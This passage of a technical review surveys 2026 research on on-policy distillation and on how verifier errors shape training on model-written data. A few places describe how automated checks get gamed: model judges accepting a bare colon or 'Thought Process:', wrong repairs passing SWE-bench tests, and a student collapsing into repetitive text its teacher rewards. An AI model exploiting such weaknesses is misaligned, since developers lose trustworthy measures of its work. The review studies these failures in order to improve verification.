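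No run used unverified teacher responses, so these results do not show that verification was harmful. Fine-tuning and on-policy distillation also differ in the source of the text, the direction of the KL and the use of soft targets. The image experiments separate some of these differences. Forward KL on teacher-written text, which is close to fine-tuning with soft targets added, ended at 59.20, while fine-tuning ended at 61.33. Soft targets alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the advantage of on-policy distillation. Student-written prefixes gave better results than teacher-written ones when the KL direction was the same, both before and after reinforcement learning.

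### Why the 2026 comparisons disagree

Zhao and colleagues tested all four combinations of KL direction and prefix source on mathematics, with Qwen3 teachers of 4 and 8 billion parameters and a student of 0.6 billion. Average accuracy was 2.45 points higher with reverse KL than with forward KL, and 1.80 points higher with student-written prefixes than with teacher-written ones. However, when training covered the first 4,096 tokens of each response, reverse KL drove the entropy close to zero, and responses often approached the length limit.

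The ranking changed again during GRPO. After the long distillation, the student trained with reverse KL on its own text scored about 45% on MATH-500, then fell to about 36% during GRPO. Its forward-KL counterpart rose from about 40% to about 45%. Dong and colleagues found the same reversal with much larger students, which makes it one of the better-supported results in this literature. A plausible reason is that reverse KL removes alternatives that reinforcement learning later needs.

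In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) found much less reason to prefer student-written text. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, with three random seeds per setting. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written prefixes and 73% with teacher-written ones. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% in every setting. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%, depending mainly on the learning rate.

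The learning rate also explained the preservation of older skills, which other researchers had credited to on-policy data. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, regardless of who wrote the text. Student-written prefixes helped on harder versions of Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but that advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

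The disagreement about reverse KL may also come from the learning rates. Zhao and colleagues used $5\times10^{-7}$, a twentieth of the lower rate in the Cambridge study by Piskorz and colleagues. If reverse KL is as sensitive to the learning rate as the Cambridge study suggests, it would do well in Zhao's set-up and badly in Piskorz's. No experiment has yet run both set-ups at matched rates. For now, forward KL on stored teacher text is a reasonable default for a developer with a limited budget, who would need to compute the teacher's text and probabilities only once.

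Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, study theoretically what a student converges to when it minimizes its average divergence from several teachers. The target is a weighted arithmetic mean of the teachers' distributions under forward KL, and a weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1, under reverse KL.

The geometric mean (reverse KL) gives more weight to confident teachers than the arithmetic mean (forward KL) does. Suppose one expert gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, and three teachers with no relevant information give it 0.5. The arithmetic mean is 0.62 and the rescaled geometric mean is 0.76. But a single misleading teacher can do far more harm under reverse KL. If the expert is combined with only one other teacher, which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.0001, the combined probability is 0.50 under forward KL and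 0.09 under reverse KL.

Long outputs add a further risk because the reverse-KL target weights an opening by how much the teachers agree on what should follow it. Suppose they agree perfectly after a wrong opening, but their distributions overlap by only 99% per token after the right one. Over 500 tokens, this multiplies the right opening's weight by 0.007. When a laboratory sends each prompt to only one specialist, both means reduce to that specialist's distribution, and these differences disappear. They return if training also keeps the student close to its starting model, which Di and colleagues treat as another teacher.

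Other results cast doubt on whether on-policy distillation works by matching the teacher's probabilities. In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) replaced the log-ratio with a reward of +1 where the teacher gives a token more probability than the student does and −1 where it gives less. On one pair of mathematics models, this averaged 65.1, compared with 64.1 for reverse KL. Rewarding only the tokens that the teacher rated much higher, under 1.5% of the total, gave 64.5. Liu and colleagues trained on only one or two tokens per response. In most of their nine teacher-student pairs, this equalled or beat training on all tokens. Some of the best students ended up further from the teacher in reverse KL than before, so their gains cannot have come from a closer match to the teacher's distribution.

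### When on-policy distillation stalls

Two studies from October 2026 examined runs in which on-policy distillation went wrong. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared self-RL teachers, which are the student itself after further reinforcement learning, with teachers that were larger models. After 200 training updates, the loss had fallen by an average of 96.2% with self-RL teachers and only 25.1% with larger ones.

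| Student and task | Teacher | Largest fall in loss | Accuracy gain (points) | Share of gap to teacher closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, code | Same model after RL | 99.5% | 7.70 | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | Qwen3-14B | 40.5% | 0.75 | 13.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | Same model after RL | 96.3% | 12.03 | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | Skywork-7B | 37.7% | 6.27 | 20.2% |
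| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | R1-Distill-7B | 34.3% | 2.80 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B after RL | 65.1% | 22.83 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 2.07 | 14.3% |

The size of the initial mismatch does not explain the difference. With its self-RL teacher, R1-Distill-1.5B started with the highest loss of all seven runs, 0.455, and still removed nearly all of it. A student can also improve a lot while closing only a small share of the gap, since the largest gain in the table, 22.83 points, came from a larger teacher that had gone through reinforcement learning.

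To analyse the stall, Zhao and colleagues treat training as a continuous process with time $t$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dt}=-2\mu(1+a)\,\mathcal{L}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the squared size of the gradient divided by twice the remaining loss, and $a$ measures whether the change in what the student writes helps the update or works against it. Progress can stop because $\mu$ is close to zero or because $a$ is close to −1. With larger teachers, the logged estimate of $\mu$ dropped by about a factor of ten while over 60% of the loss remained. The estimate includes sampling noise, and the study does not establish why the gradient weakens. Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses beforehand did not help in the two cases tested. Accuracy ended at 40.2% and 22.6%, compared with 42.7% and 22.7% without it.

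The drawback of a self-RL teacher is that its developer already has the better model. Such teachers make sense when there are several to combine, as in the specialist approach, where a laboratory can train every teacher from a common starting model. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) offers some support for this. In a test with five domains, a Qwen3-4B student recovered the skills of a finance teacher trained by reinforcement learning, but struggled to recover those of medical and tool-use teachers trained by supervised fine-tuning. Starting the student from the teachers' merged weights improved the results.

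### When on-policy distillation collapses

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, studied a worse failure, in which the loss converges normally but the outputs become useless. They distilled Qwen3-4B into the untuned base version of Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own responses hit the limit, and none contained severe repetition.

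Cui and colleagues explain this by treating the teacher as a reward model that gives the student a higher reward for tokens the teacher rates as more probable. Once a phrase has occurred several times in a row, another repetition is easy to predict, so a teacher that would never have started the loop may still give its continuation a high score. They found that this teacher gave higher scores to overlong, repetitive responses from the student even before training began. In 2023, Gu and colleagues had seen small students produce repeated phrases with high teacher scores, and had reduced the problem by sampling from a mix of the teacher's and student's probabilities. A teacher that writes good answers may therefore still be poor at scoring another model's.

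In the runs that succeeded, with self-RL teachers, distillation mostly made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve. One student went from 20.9% to 37.1% on the AIME problems. To find out whether it had learned to solve new ones, Cui and colleagues took every problem that only the distilled student had solved in 256 attempts, gave the original student 768 more attempts and checked the solutions by hand. They found no problem that only the distilled student could solve. Because only the original student got extra attempts, this test can't show whether distillation made the student unable to solve some problems it could solve before.

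Both tested remedies limit what the teacher can reward. Fine-tuning the student first leaves fewer repetitive responses for the teacher to reinforce, which helped against collapse although it had not helped against the stall. The other excludes from training every attempt that reaches the length limit, and it raised average accuracy by 3.08 points with the same teacher. This rule is a simple verifier that rejects outputs by length without checking the answer.

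## What wrongly accepted outputs cost

A length limit accepts every short wrong answer. Answer keys, test suites and model judges catch far more mistakes, but they also accept some wrong outputs. Fine-tuning then makes those outputs more likely, along with the correct ones. How much of the selected data is wrong depends on the verifier's error rates and on how often the generator is right.

### Bayes' rule and hard problems

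Let $c$ be the probability that one attempt is correct. Let $\phi$ be the verifier's recall, the share of correct outputs it accepts, and $\psi$ its false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts. By Bayes' rule, the precision of the selected data is

$$\frac{c\,\phi}{c\,\phi+(1-c)\,\psi}.$$

Suppose a generator is right in 10% of its attempts, and a verifier accepts every correct attempt and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts all 100 correct ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. It classifies 91% of the attempts correctly, yet 90 of the 190 it accepts, or 47%, are wrong.

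The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\phi}{\psi}.$$

This verifier multiplies the odds of correctness by 10 on every problem. If the generator solves a problem half the time, the odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, and 9% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If it solves the problem once in 100 attempts, the odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, and 91% are wrong. More of the accepted outputs are wrong on hard problems because the generator makes many more wrong attempts for each correct one, even though each wrong attempt is no more likely to pass than on an easy problem.

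This is hard to detect from the pass rate. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs, a problem that the generator never solves still has a pass rate of 10%, and all the data selected for it is wrong. If one attempt in eight passes, only about 3% of attempts are correct, and 78% of the accepted ones are wrong.

Rao and colleagues use the same formula to prove that the expected share of false positives rises with the number of attempts a problem needs before one passes. In their human check, described earlier, the share rose from 28% to 49%, and it was 35% for problems that needed three or four attempts. This rise is smaller than the simple model predicts. With a constant false-positive rate of 10%, the wrong share would go from 11% when half of attempts pass to 78% when one in eight passes. Each group probably mixed easier and harder problems, which would shrink the difference between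 groups. Two language models that also rechecked the accepted answers reported at most about half as many errors as the human experts, so a developer who audits selected data with another model may miss many of the errors.

Drawing more samples per problem also makes it more likely that one will match a wrong answer in the key. When Rao and colleagues changed 20% of the answers in their key to 0, the share of cases in which a sample matched the false answer rose from 4.3% with two samples per problem to 28.1% with 16.

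### Measured error rates

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates from 58 studies published up to September 2026. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, their precision was at least 0.99 and their average recall was 0.86 to 0.93, but recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58 on general science questions. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, and these most often used an unexpected language, format or notation. Such programs can also accept wrong answers because of bugs, as one did with any answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or larger.

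Test suites tend to accept wrong programs rather than reject correct ones, because a wrong program passes if no test covers its fault. The original tests for MBPP accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger suite rejected, although on inspection only about half of these were wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, a deliberate search for loopholes found a wrong repair that passed the tests in 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Tests written by a language model can also reject correct programs. In one set of repaired test suites, 61.9% rejected the reference solution.

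Model-based verifiers more often err by accepting too many outputs, though not always. The table applies Bayes' rule to three measured pairs of error rates and to the verifier from the example.

| Verifier | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Wrong share if 50% of attempts are correct | If 10% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 100% | 10% | 9% | 47% | 91% |
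| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 89.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 29% | 78% | 98% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 60.8% | 2.0% | 3% | 23% | 77% |

The reward model rejects nearly 40% of correct answers but still gives much cleaner data than the language model, because precision depends on the ratio $\phi/\psi$. Its low false-positive rate may be an underestimate, since the wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to recognize than natural mistakes.

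A model-based verifier can accept a response that doesn't attempt the problem, such as one containing only a colon or a stock opening like "Thought Process:". Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted such responses 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and GPT-o1 6.0%. Training a judge on truncated responses labelled as wrong lowered its false acceptance rate to 0.1%, but the researchers tested this only on fixed outputs.

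Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of attempts are correct, and each judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. With one judge, 47% of accepted answers are wrong. If a second judge must also accept each answer and the two judges' errors are independent, only 1% of wrong answers pass both, and the share falls to 8%. It stays at 47% if they always accept the same wrong answers. One study in the synthesis found that nine frontier models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

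A verifier's error rates also change with the generator and the problem. One verifier that worked without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak generator and 83% from a strong one, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more convincing. It rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. Applying Bayes' rule with constant error rates can therefore understate the share of wrong answers in the accepted data for hard problems. In the 10% example, halving recall with the false-positive rate unchanged would raise that share from 47% to 64%.

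### Random and systematic errors

Gupta and Joshi call verifier errors random if every wrong output is equally likely to be accepted and every correct output is equally likely to be rejected, whatever the prompt. A verifier that decides by coin flip makes errors of this kind. Errors are systematic if they depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. For example, a judge makes systematic errors if it accepts any response that begins with a certain phrase.

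In imitation learning, the harm from wrongly accepted outputs depends on how similar they are to one another. Suppose 20% of a generator's outputs pass, and a tenth of these are wrong. If the errors are random, the wrong outputs may contain hundreds of unrelated mistakes, each making up only a tiny share of the training data. If the wrong outputs are all the same stock phrase, that phrase makes up 10% of the selected data, five times its original share, and a model can learn it easily. The model will then produce the phrase more often in later rounds of selection. The experiments in the rest of this section mostly concern errors that vary between outputs, so they may understate the harm from systematic ones.

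### What wrong programs cost

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from wrongly accepted outputs by putting known numbers of wrong programs into the training data. They lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 reference solutions to introductory APPS problems, and the resulting model solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems on the first attempt. They then sampled eight programs for each of 1,500 training problems and compared three rules for accepting them. Each training set combined 1,300 programs accepted under one rule with the 300 reference solutions.

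| Accepted programs | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.4% | 41.5% |
| Pass all tests | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Pass at least half the tests, but not all | 22.5% | 41.0% |
| Valid syntax, but fail some test | 20.3% | 38.3% |

All the programs in the last two rows were wrong, yet training on those that passed at least half the tests still raised first-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points. Models can evidently learn something useful from partly correct programs, and a pass-fail definition of precision does not measure this. Training on programs selected only for valid syntax did not lower first-attempt accuracy, but it reduced the number of problems that the model could solve in eight attempts.

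In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied only precision. They replaced some correct programs with wrong ones for the same problems, and kept the problems, the reference solutions and the total of 1,300 programs the same. The gains below are percentage points over the starting model, averaged over 23 training runs.

| Precision | Measured gain | Precision × gain from clean data |
|---|---|---|
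| 1 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 0.875 | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 0.75 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain is nearly proportional to precision. Data that is half wrong gives about half the benefit of clean data, and even three-quarters wrong data helps a little. Zhou and colleagues settled their analysis on 150 of the held-out problems before adding the other 320, and those 320 alone showed the same pattern, with the gain falling from 7.77 points to 2.05. Training on the clean set here gave a larger gain than training on the all-tests set in the first experiment because they built the two sets differently, so the absolute gains are not comparable.

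Another experiment shows that wrong programs affect training rather than just taking up space in the dataset. The straight line doesn't establish this, because it would also result if correct programs helped and wrong ones had no effect. The experiment began with 944 correct programs, and the changes below are relative to training on those.

| Training programs | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
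| 708 correct, 236 wrong | −2.17 |
| 708 correct | −0.91 |
| 708 correct, with repeats to make 944 | +0.40 |

Only the loss in the first row is statistically distinguishable from zero. Removing the 236 wrong programs produced a better model than keeping them, even though the model trained for a quarter fewer steps on the smaller set. A developer who suspects that part of a data set is wrong can therefore improve the model by deleting that part, even without replacing it.

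### What rejected correct programs cost

Zhou and colleagues then compared false positives with false negatives. They sampled 48 programs per problem and built several training sets of 944 programs, keeping the number of programs for each problem the same across sets. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones (false positives) lowered accuracy by 1.58 points. Hiding three quarters of the available correct programs (false negatives) and filling the set from the remaining quarter changed accuracy by −0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.74 to +0.63. When a 25% error budget was split evenly between the two kinds of mistake, accuracy fell by 0.87 points, close to the 0.79 expected from the false positives alone.

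Correct programs for the same problem can largely replace one another, so if a verifier wrongly rejects one, a developer who has sampled enough can use another. This doesn't work for a false positive, because it puts a wrong program directly into the training set.

This is a good argument for strict verifiers, but high precision compensates for low recall only if enough correct outputs survive on each problem that matters, and real verifiers may not meet that condition. Zhou and colleagues hid correct programs evenly, so every problem stayed in the data. A verifier that rejects all answers in one notation would remove a whole kind of solution. One that rejects half the correct answers to hard problems and almost none to easy ones, like the verifier in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, would shift the data towards easy problems.

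Low recall also increases computing time, because the developer must sample more to fill the same training set. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it would be better to use that time to draw more samples under a looser rule. They trained on 900 programs selected from either 8 or 32 samples per problem. The strict rule accepted programs that passed every test, and the loose rule accepted those that passed at least half but not all. Under the strict rule, quadrupling the samples raised accuracy on 150 held-out problems by 1.62 points. Under the loose rule, the gain was 0.31 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The strict rule with 8 samples also beat the loose rule with 32 by 1.78 points.

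A plausible explanation is that some of the extra samples solve problems for which no correct program had been found. Under the strict rule, the extra samples add new correct examples, while under the loose rule they mostly add programs that are partly wrong. Running the tests takes the same compute per program under either rule.

### Games that launch

The difference between verifiers was much larger on another task in the same study, GameCraft-Bench, in which a model reads a one-paragraph brief and writes a complete game for Godot, an open-source game engine. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects and tested it on 25 tasks from four kinds of game it had not trained on.

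The strict verifier launched each game without a display and accepted it only if the engine reported no errors in its scripts, files or resources. The lenient verifier only opened and closed the project, and the engine could exit normally even when scripts failed to load. The starting model wrote 888 projects for the training tasks. The lenient verifier accepted 887 of them, and the strict verifier accepted 73.

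| Training | New games that launch without errors | Tasks with at least one such game in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference projects only | 8.8% | 84% |
| One strict round | 13.6% | 88% |
| Two strict rounds | 30.9% | 100% |
| Three strict rounds | 42.2% | 100% |
| One lenient round | 8.6% | 84% |
| Repeated reference projects | 5.6% | 84% |

The first strict round and the lenient round each added 67 generated projects. Of the lenient round's projects, 54 were broken, and that round produced none of the strict round's gain. Adding 67 copies of reference projects made the model worse, so the strict round's gain did not come simply from more training text. Three runs of the strict loop with different random seeds ended at an average of 43.7%. Zhou and colleagues ran the lenient verifier for only one round, so the experiment doesn't show how the two verifiers would have compared after three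 rounds.

The main measure is whether a game launches, which is also what the strict verifier checked, but a game can launch and still ignore its brief. A separate model, whose verdicts were not used for training, judged which games both launched and followed their briefs. The share of all attempts that did both rose from 5.0% to 14.4% over three rounds. Launches rose proportionally more, which implies that the share of launching games that fit their brief fell from about 57% to 34%.

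### Why reinforcement learning reverses the costs

Rejected correct answers are nearly harmless in fine-tuning because the model never trains on them. In GRPO they stay in the group with a reward of zero, and training lowers their probability.

Suppose all eight solutions in a GRPO group are correct. A perfect verifier gives them equal rewards, so the group has no effect on training. If the verifier wrongly rejects one, the average reward is 0.875. Before rescaling, each accepted solution has an advantage of +0.125 and the rejected one has −0.875, so training pushes down the rejected solution seven times as hard as it pushes up each of the others. False positives cannot affect this group because it contains no wrong solutions.

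Zhou and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on 50 problems that the model initially solved between 25% and 75% of the time. One verifier rejected 25% of correct programs, and another accepted 25% of incorrect ones. Both had a Youden index (recall minus false-positive rate) of 0.75.

| Verifier | Groups with no training signal | Model's programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 48.8% | 69.6% |
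| 25% of wrong programs accepted | 36.7% | 62.9% |
| 25% of correct programs rejected | 14.1% | 60.8% |

False negatives created training signals in many groups that should have had none, and those signals penalized correct programs. On held-out problems, the model trained with false negatives scored 1.90 points lower than the one trained with false positives. The 95% interval for that difference includes zero (−5.08 to +0.96), so the experiment shows a difference in the training signal but only suggests one in the final model.

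Another study in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis found the opposite in reinforcement learning on code, where false positives did more harm than false negatives. At a Youden index of 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most verifier errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a perfect verifier. The mix of problems might explain the disagreement. False negatives do their harm in groups with many correct solutions, which were common in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, while harder problems lead to more wrong solutions that a verifier could accept.

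### A theorem with a breakdown point

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, give a theory in which wrong training data costs nothing up to a certain point and everything beyond it. Their generator assigns one of two labels to each input and is wrong with probability $e=1-c$. A verifier keeps correctly labelled examples with probability $\phi$ and wrongly labelled ones with probability $\psi$. A linear classifier then trains on the examples that remain. The breakdown point is

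$$e^{*}=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

As the number of examples goes to infinity, the classifier reaches 100% accuracy if $e<e^{*}$ and 0% if $e>e^{*}$, where accuracy means agreement with the best possible classifier. The breakdown point $e^{*}$ is one half without a filter, where $\psi=\phi$, and rises to 1 with a perfect filter, where $\psi=0$.

The breakdown point is the error rate at which precision falls to one half. Accepted correct and accepted wrong examples are equally common when $(1-e)\phi=e\psi$, and solving for $e$ gives $\phi/(\phi+\psi)$, which equals $e^{*}$. In the example that opened this section, the breakdown point is 0.909. A generator that is wrong 90% of the time is just below this, so the theorem predicts a perfect classifier even though 47% of the accepted examples are wrong. At an error rate of 92%, it predicts a classifier that is always wrong.

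The sharp drop in performance occurs because there are only two labels and unlimited data. With two labels, a wrong example has exactly the opposite effect on training from a correct one, so they cancel and the majority determines what the model learns. With enough data, even a tiny majority of correct examples outweighs random variation.

El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, studied the same kind of problem when the number of examples is only a fixed multiple of the number of input features. The classifier's signal is still proportional to $\phi(1-e)-\psi e$, the surplus of accepted correct examples over accepted wrong ones, but the limited data adds noise. The breakdown point is the same, but accuracy passes smoothly through 50% there instead of jumping from 100% to 0%. The change is steeper when there are more examples per feature.

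### Why the experiment has a slope

Limited data can explain why a real curve is smoother than the theorem's, but not why the results on APPS were so close to a straight line, with no visible change as precision passed one half.

Unlike the theory's classifier, a language model may sample its answer. Suppose a model matches its selected data exactly and 60% of the outputs for a prompt are correct. If it samples, it will be right 60% of the time, and at a precision of 40% it will be right 40% of the time, so accuracy falls in proportion to precision. If it always gives the more likely of two answers, it will be right every time at 60% precision and never at 40%. Zhou and colleagues sampled programs at a temperature of 0.8, so their experiment is closer to the sampling case. Testing the same models with the most likely token at each step would show how much of the slope comes from sampling.

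Wrong programs also differ from one another, whereas with only two labels, every wrong answer to a question is the same. If 40% of the data shows one correct solution and the other 60% is split evenly among 60 different mistakes, the correct solution is still by far the most common. Even a model that always chose the most likely answer could then produce the correct solution with a precision below one half. Systematic errors remove this protection because they repeat the same wrong output.

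Feng and colleagues' experiment with a generative model supports this reading. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, and counted a result as correct if it was within 1%. The transformer was right about 20% of the time. They then trained new models on up to 10 million of its results, using verifiers that kept all the correct results and varying shares of the wrong ones. Performance rose gradually as the verifiers rejected more wrong results. Without a verifier, even 10 million examples produced a model worse than the original transformer, while a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy.

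New models began to beat the generator when the verifier's breakdown point reached about 0.65. By Bayes' rule, only about one-third of the selected data was then correct. This does not contradict the theorem, because beating a generator that is right 20% of the time is much easier than reaching the theorem's perfect accuracy. But it suggests that one half has no special importance outside two-label problems.

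The breakdown point was still useful for comparing verifiers before training. A better generator is not necessarily a better verifier. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better news summaries than Llama-2, but the training data it selected from Llama-2's summaries was only about as good as a random selection. Llama-2 selected better data from its own summaries, and Feng and colleagues' estimates of the breakdown point ranked the two verifiers in the same order.

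Average precision can also hide errors concentrated in hard problems. If four-fifths of the selected data is 95% correct and the remaining fifth, from hard problems, is 10% correct, overall precision is 78%. The straight line would predict a loss of about a fifth of the gain, but 90% of what the model imitates on the hard problems is wrong.

### When a looser rule gives a better model

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) found that accepting programming solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests generally gave better models than accepting only those that passed them all. This seems to contradict the case for strict verification. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote both the solutions and the tests. Each training set had 70,000 of these solutions and the same amount of public code.

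Faulty tests are an obvious explanation. If a problem has five tests and each has a 10% chance of wrongly failing correct programs, a correct program passes all five only 59% of the time, but it passes at least four 92% of the time. A looser threshold would then recover many correct programs, and it would admit few wrong ones if those usually fail several tests.

An expert review of 300 Python samples confirmed that the tests were poor. Only 21% of the tests were both correct and complete, and another 53.6% were correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that failed the model-written tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. However, the review covered only the simplest kind of test suite, which the model wrote from the problem description alone. With those tests, lowering the threshold to 70% made the trained model half a point worse on LBPP, a hard coding benchmark. The lower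 threshold helped by about one point when the model wrote richer tests, after also seeing a candidate solution and looking for untested cases. Faulty tests may well explain that gain, but nobody reviewed the richer tests in the same way.

The clearest evidence is that strict filtering removes hard problems. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one improved the trained model by 3 points, but requiring three or four made it worse again, and the stricter rules removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. Gureja and colleagues then varied the mix of problems directly, using a threshold of 60%. Training on 40% hard and 20% easy problems produced a model 6 points better than training with those shares reversed. Losing enough hard problems can therefore outweigh the benefit of cleaner solutions.

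The effect of losing variety is harder to test. Judges based on two other language models selected solutions that overlapped by only about a third with those chosen by the richer tests, yet models trained on the different selections performed about equally well. Many different selections can apparently be good enough, which is consistent with strict tests discarding useful variety but doesn't measure how much variety helps.

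Gureja and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same 41,000 problems. The correct solutions passed 85% of their tests on average and the incorrect ones 5%, and training on the correct ones produced a model that scored 3 points higher. This agrees with the results on APPS, where Zhou and colleagues controlled which problems were in the data. In their experiments, accepting any program that passed at least half the tests did 0.98 points worse than requiring it to pass all of them. The APPS tests came with the benchmark, so they were probably more reliable than tests written by a model for each new problem.

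The two studies therefore disagree mainly about the other effects of a strict rule, and less about correctness. Hard problems are valuable for training, but by Bayes' rule they should also produce the most false positives. Lowering the threshold keeps more hard problems but also lets in more wrong solutions. If reliable tests are available and the generator sometimes solves the hard problems, a developer can instead keep the strict rule and sample more solutions to those problems.

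## When filtering for correctness makes no difference

Filtering answers showed no clear benefit in a very large public test of the assumption behind strict verifiers, that correct data is the best data. In later experiments, many models still improved when trained entirely on solutions with wrong answers.

### Filters in OpenThoughts

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build training data for reasoning models. In each one they changed one step of the process, collected 31,600 question-answer pairs and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They averaged the model's scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. In most experiments DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, each with a long reasoning trace (the written steps before the final answer).

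The filters were tested by generating 63,200 answers, applying a filter and drawing 31,600 pairs from those that remained. The table shows results for mathematics data.

| Answers kept | All eight benchmarks | Mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| A random half | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| The 8 shortest of 16 per question | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Only those in English | 41.1 | 63.1 |
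| Only those a GPT model verified | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| Only those without long paragraphs | 38.0 | 64.5 |

No filter beat random selection, and verification by a GPT model gave a mathematics score 3.4 points lower. The standard errors are about one point for mathematics and half a point for the overall average. The best filter for code was a text classifier trained to tell R1's answers from a weaker model's, and the best for science was keeping the longest answers. Neither clearly improved on keeping everything, so Guha and colleagues did not filter answers for their final set of 1.2 million examples. Training on that set raised the same 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 from 8% to 53%.

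Other choices affected the results much more than filtering did. Average scores differed by 17.2 points between the best and worst sources of coding questions. Selecting questions that a language model rated as difficult, or answered at length, added about 6 points for code and 4 for mathematics over random selection. Replacing R1 as teacher with QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, added 1.9 points for code data and 2.6 for mathematics data, even though R1 itself scored higher on several benchmarks, including by 23 points on one set of science and engineering exam questions.

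The result may not hold for larger students. On an earlier set of 114,000 examples, verification lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter model's from 62.1 to 64.5. The choice of verifier also mattered. When a language model judged the mathematics answers, the trained model scored 44.0% on AIME 2025. When a rule-based checker judged them, only 83,000 examples remained and the trained model scored 22.7%. The difference in training set size makes this comparison hard to interpret, but rule-based checkers are known to reject many correct answers.

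### Training only on wrong answers

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared training on correct model-written solutions, wrong model-written solutions and human solutions. Their main teacher, Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote 64 solutions to each training problem at a temperature of 0.8. A program marked each solution correct or wrong by its final answer, or by test results for code. Where a problem had both correct and wrong solutions, they randomly chose one of each. The human solutions came with the benchmarks. The table gives each student's highest accuracy in per cent. The first column of scores is for the untrained student with four worked examples in its prompt.

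| Task and student | Before training | Human solutions | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
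| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

The Gemma and Llama students did better when trained on the teacher's solutions than on human ones, even when every final answer from the teacher was wrong. On MATH this advantage was only two points, or 10 of the 500 test problems, although Chandra and colleagues report that significance tests support their findings for Gemma-2-2B. For Llama the advantage depends on using the best score. Averaged over all runs, Llama scored 17% with human solutions, 15% with teacher solutions that had wrong answers and 18% with those that had correct answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which could already solve 53% of the MATH problems, did best with human solutions, scoring 56%, compared with 53% for wrong teacher solutions and 52% for correct ones.

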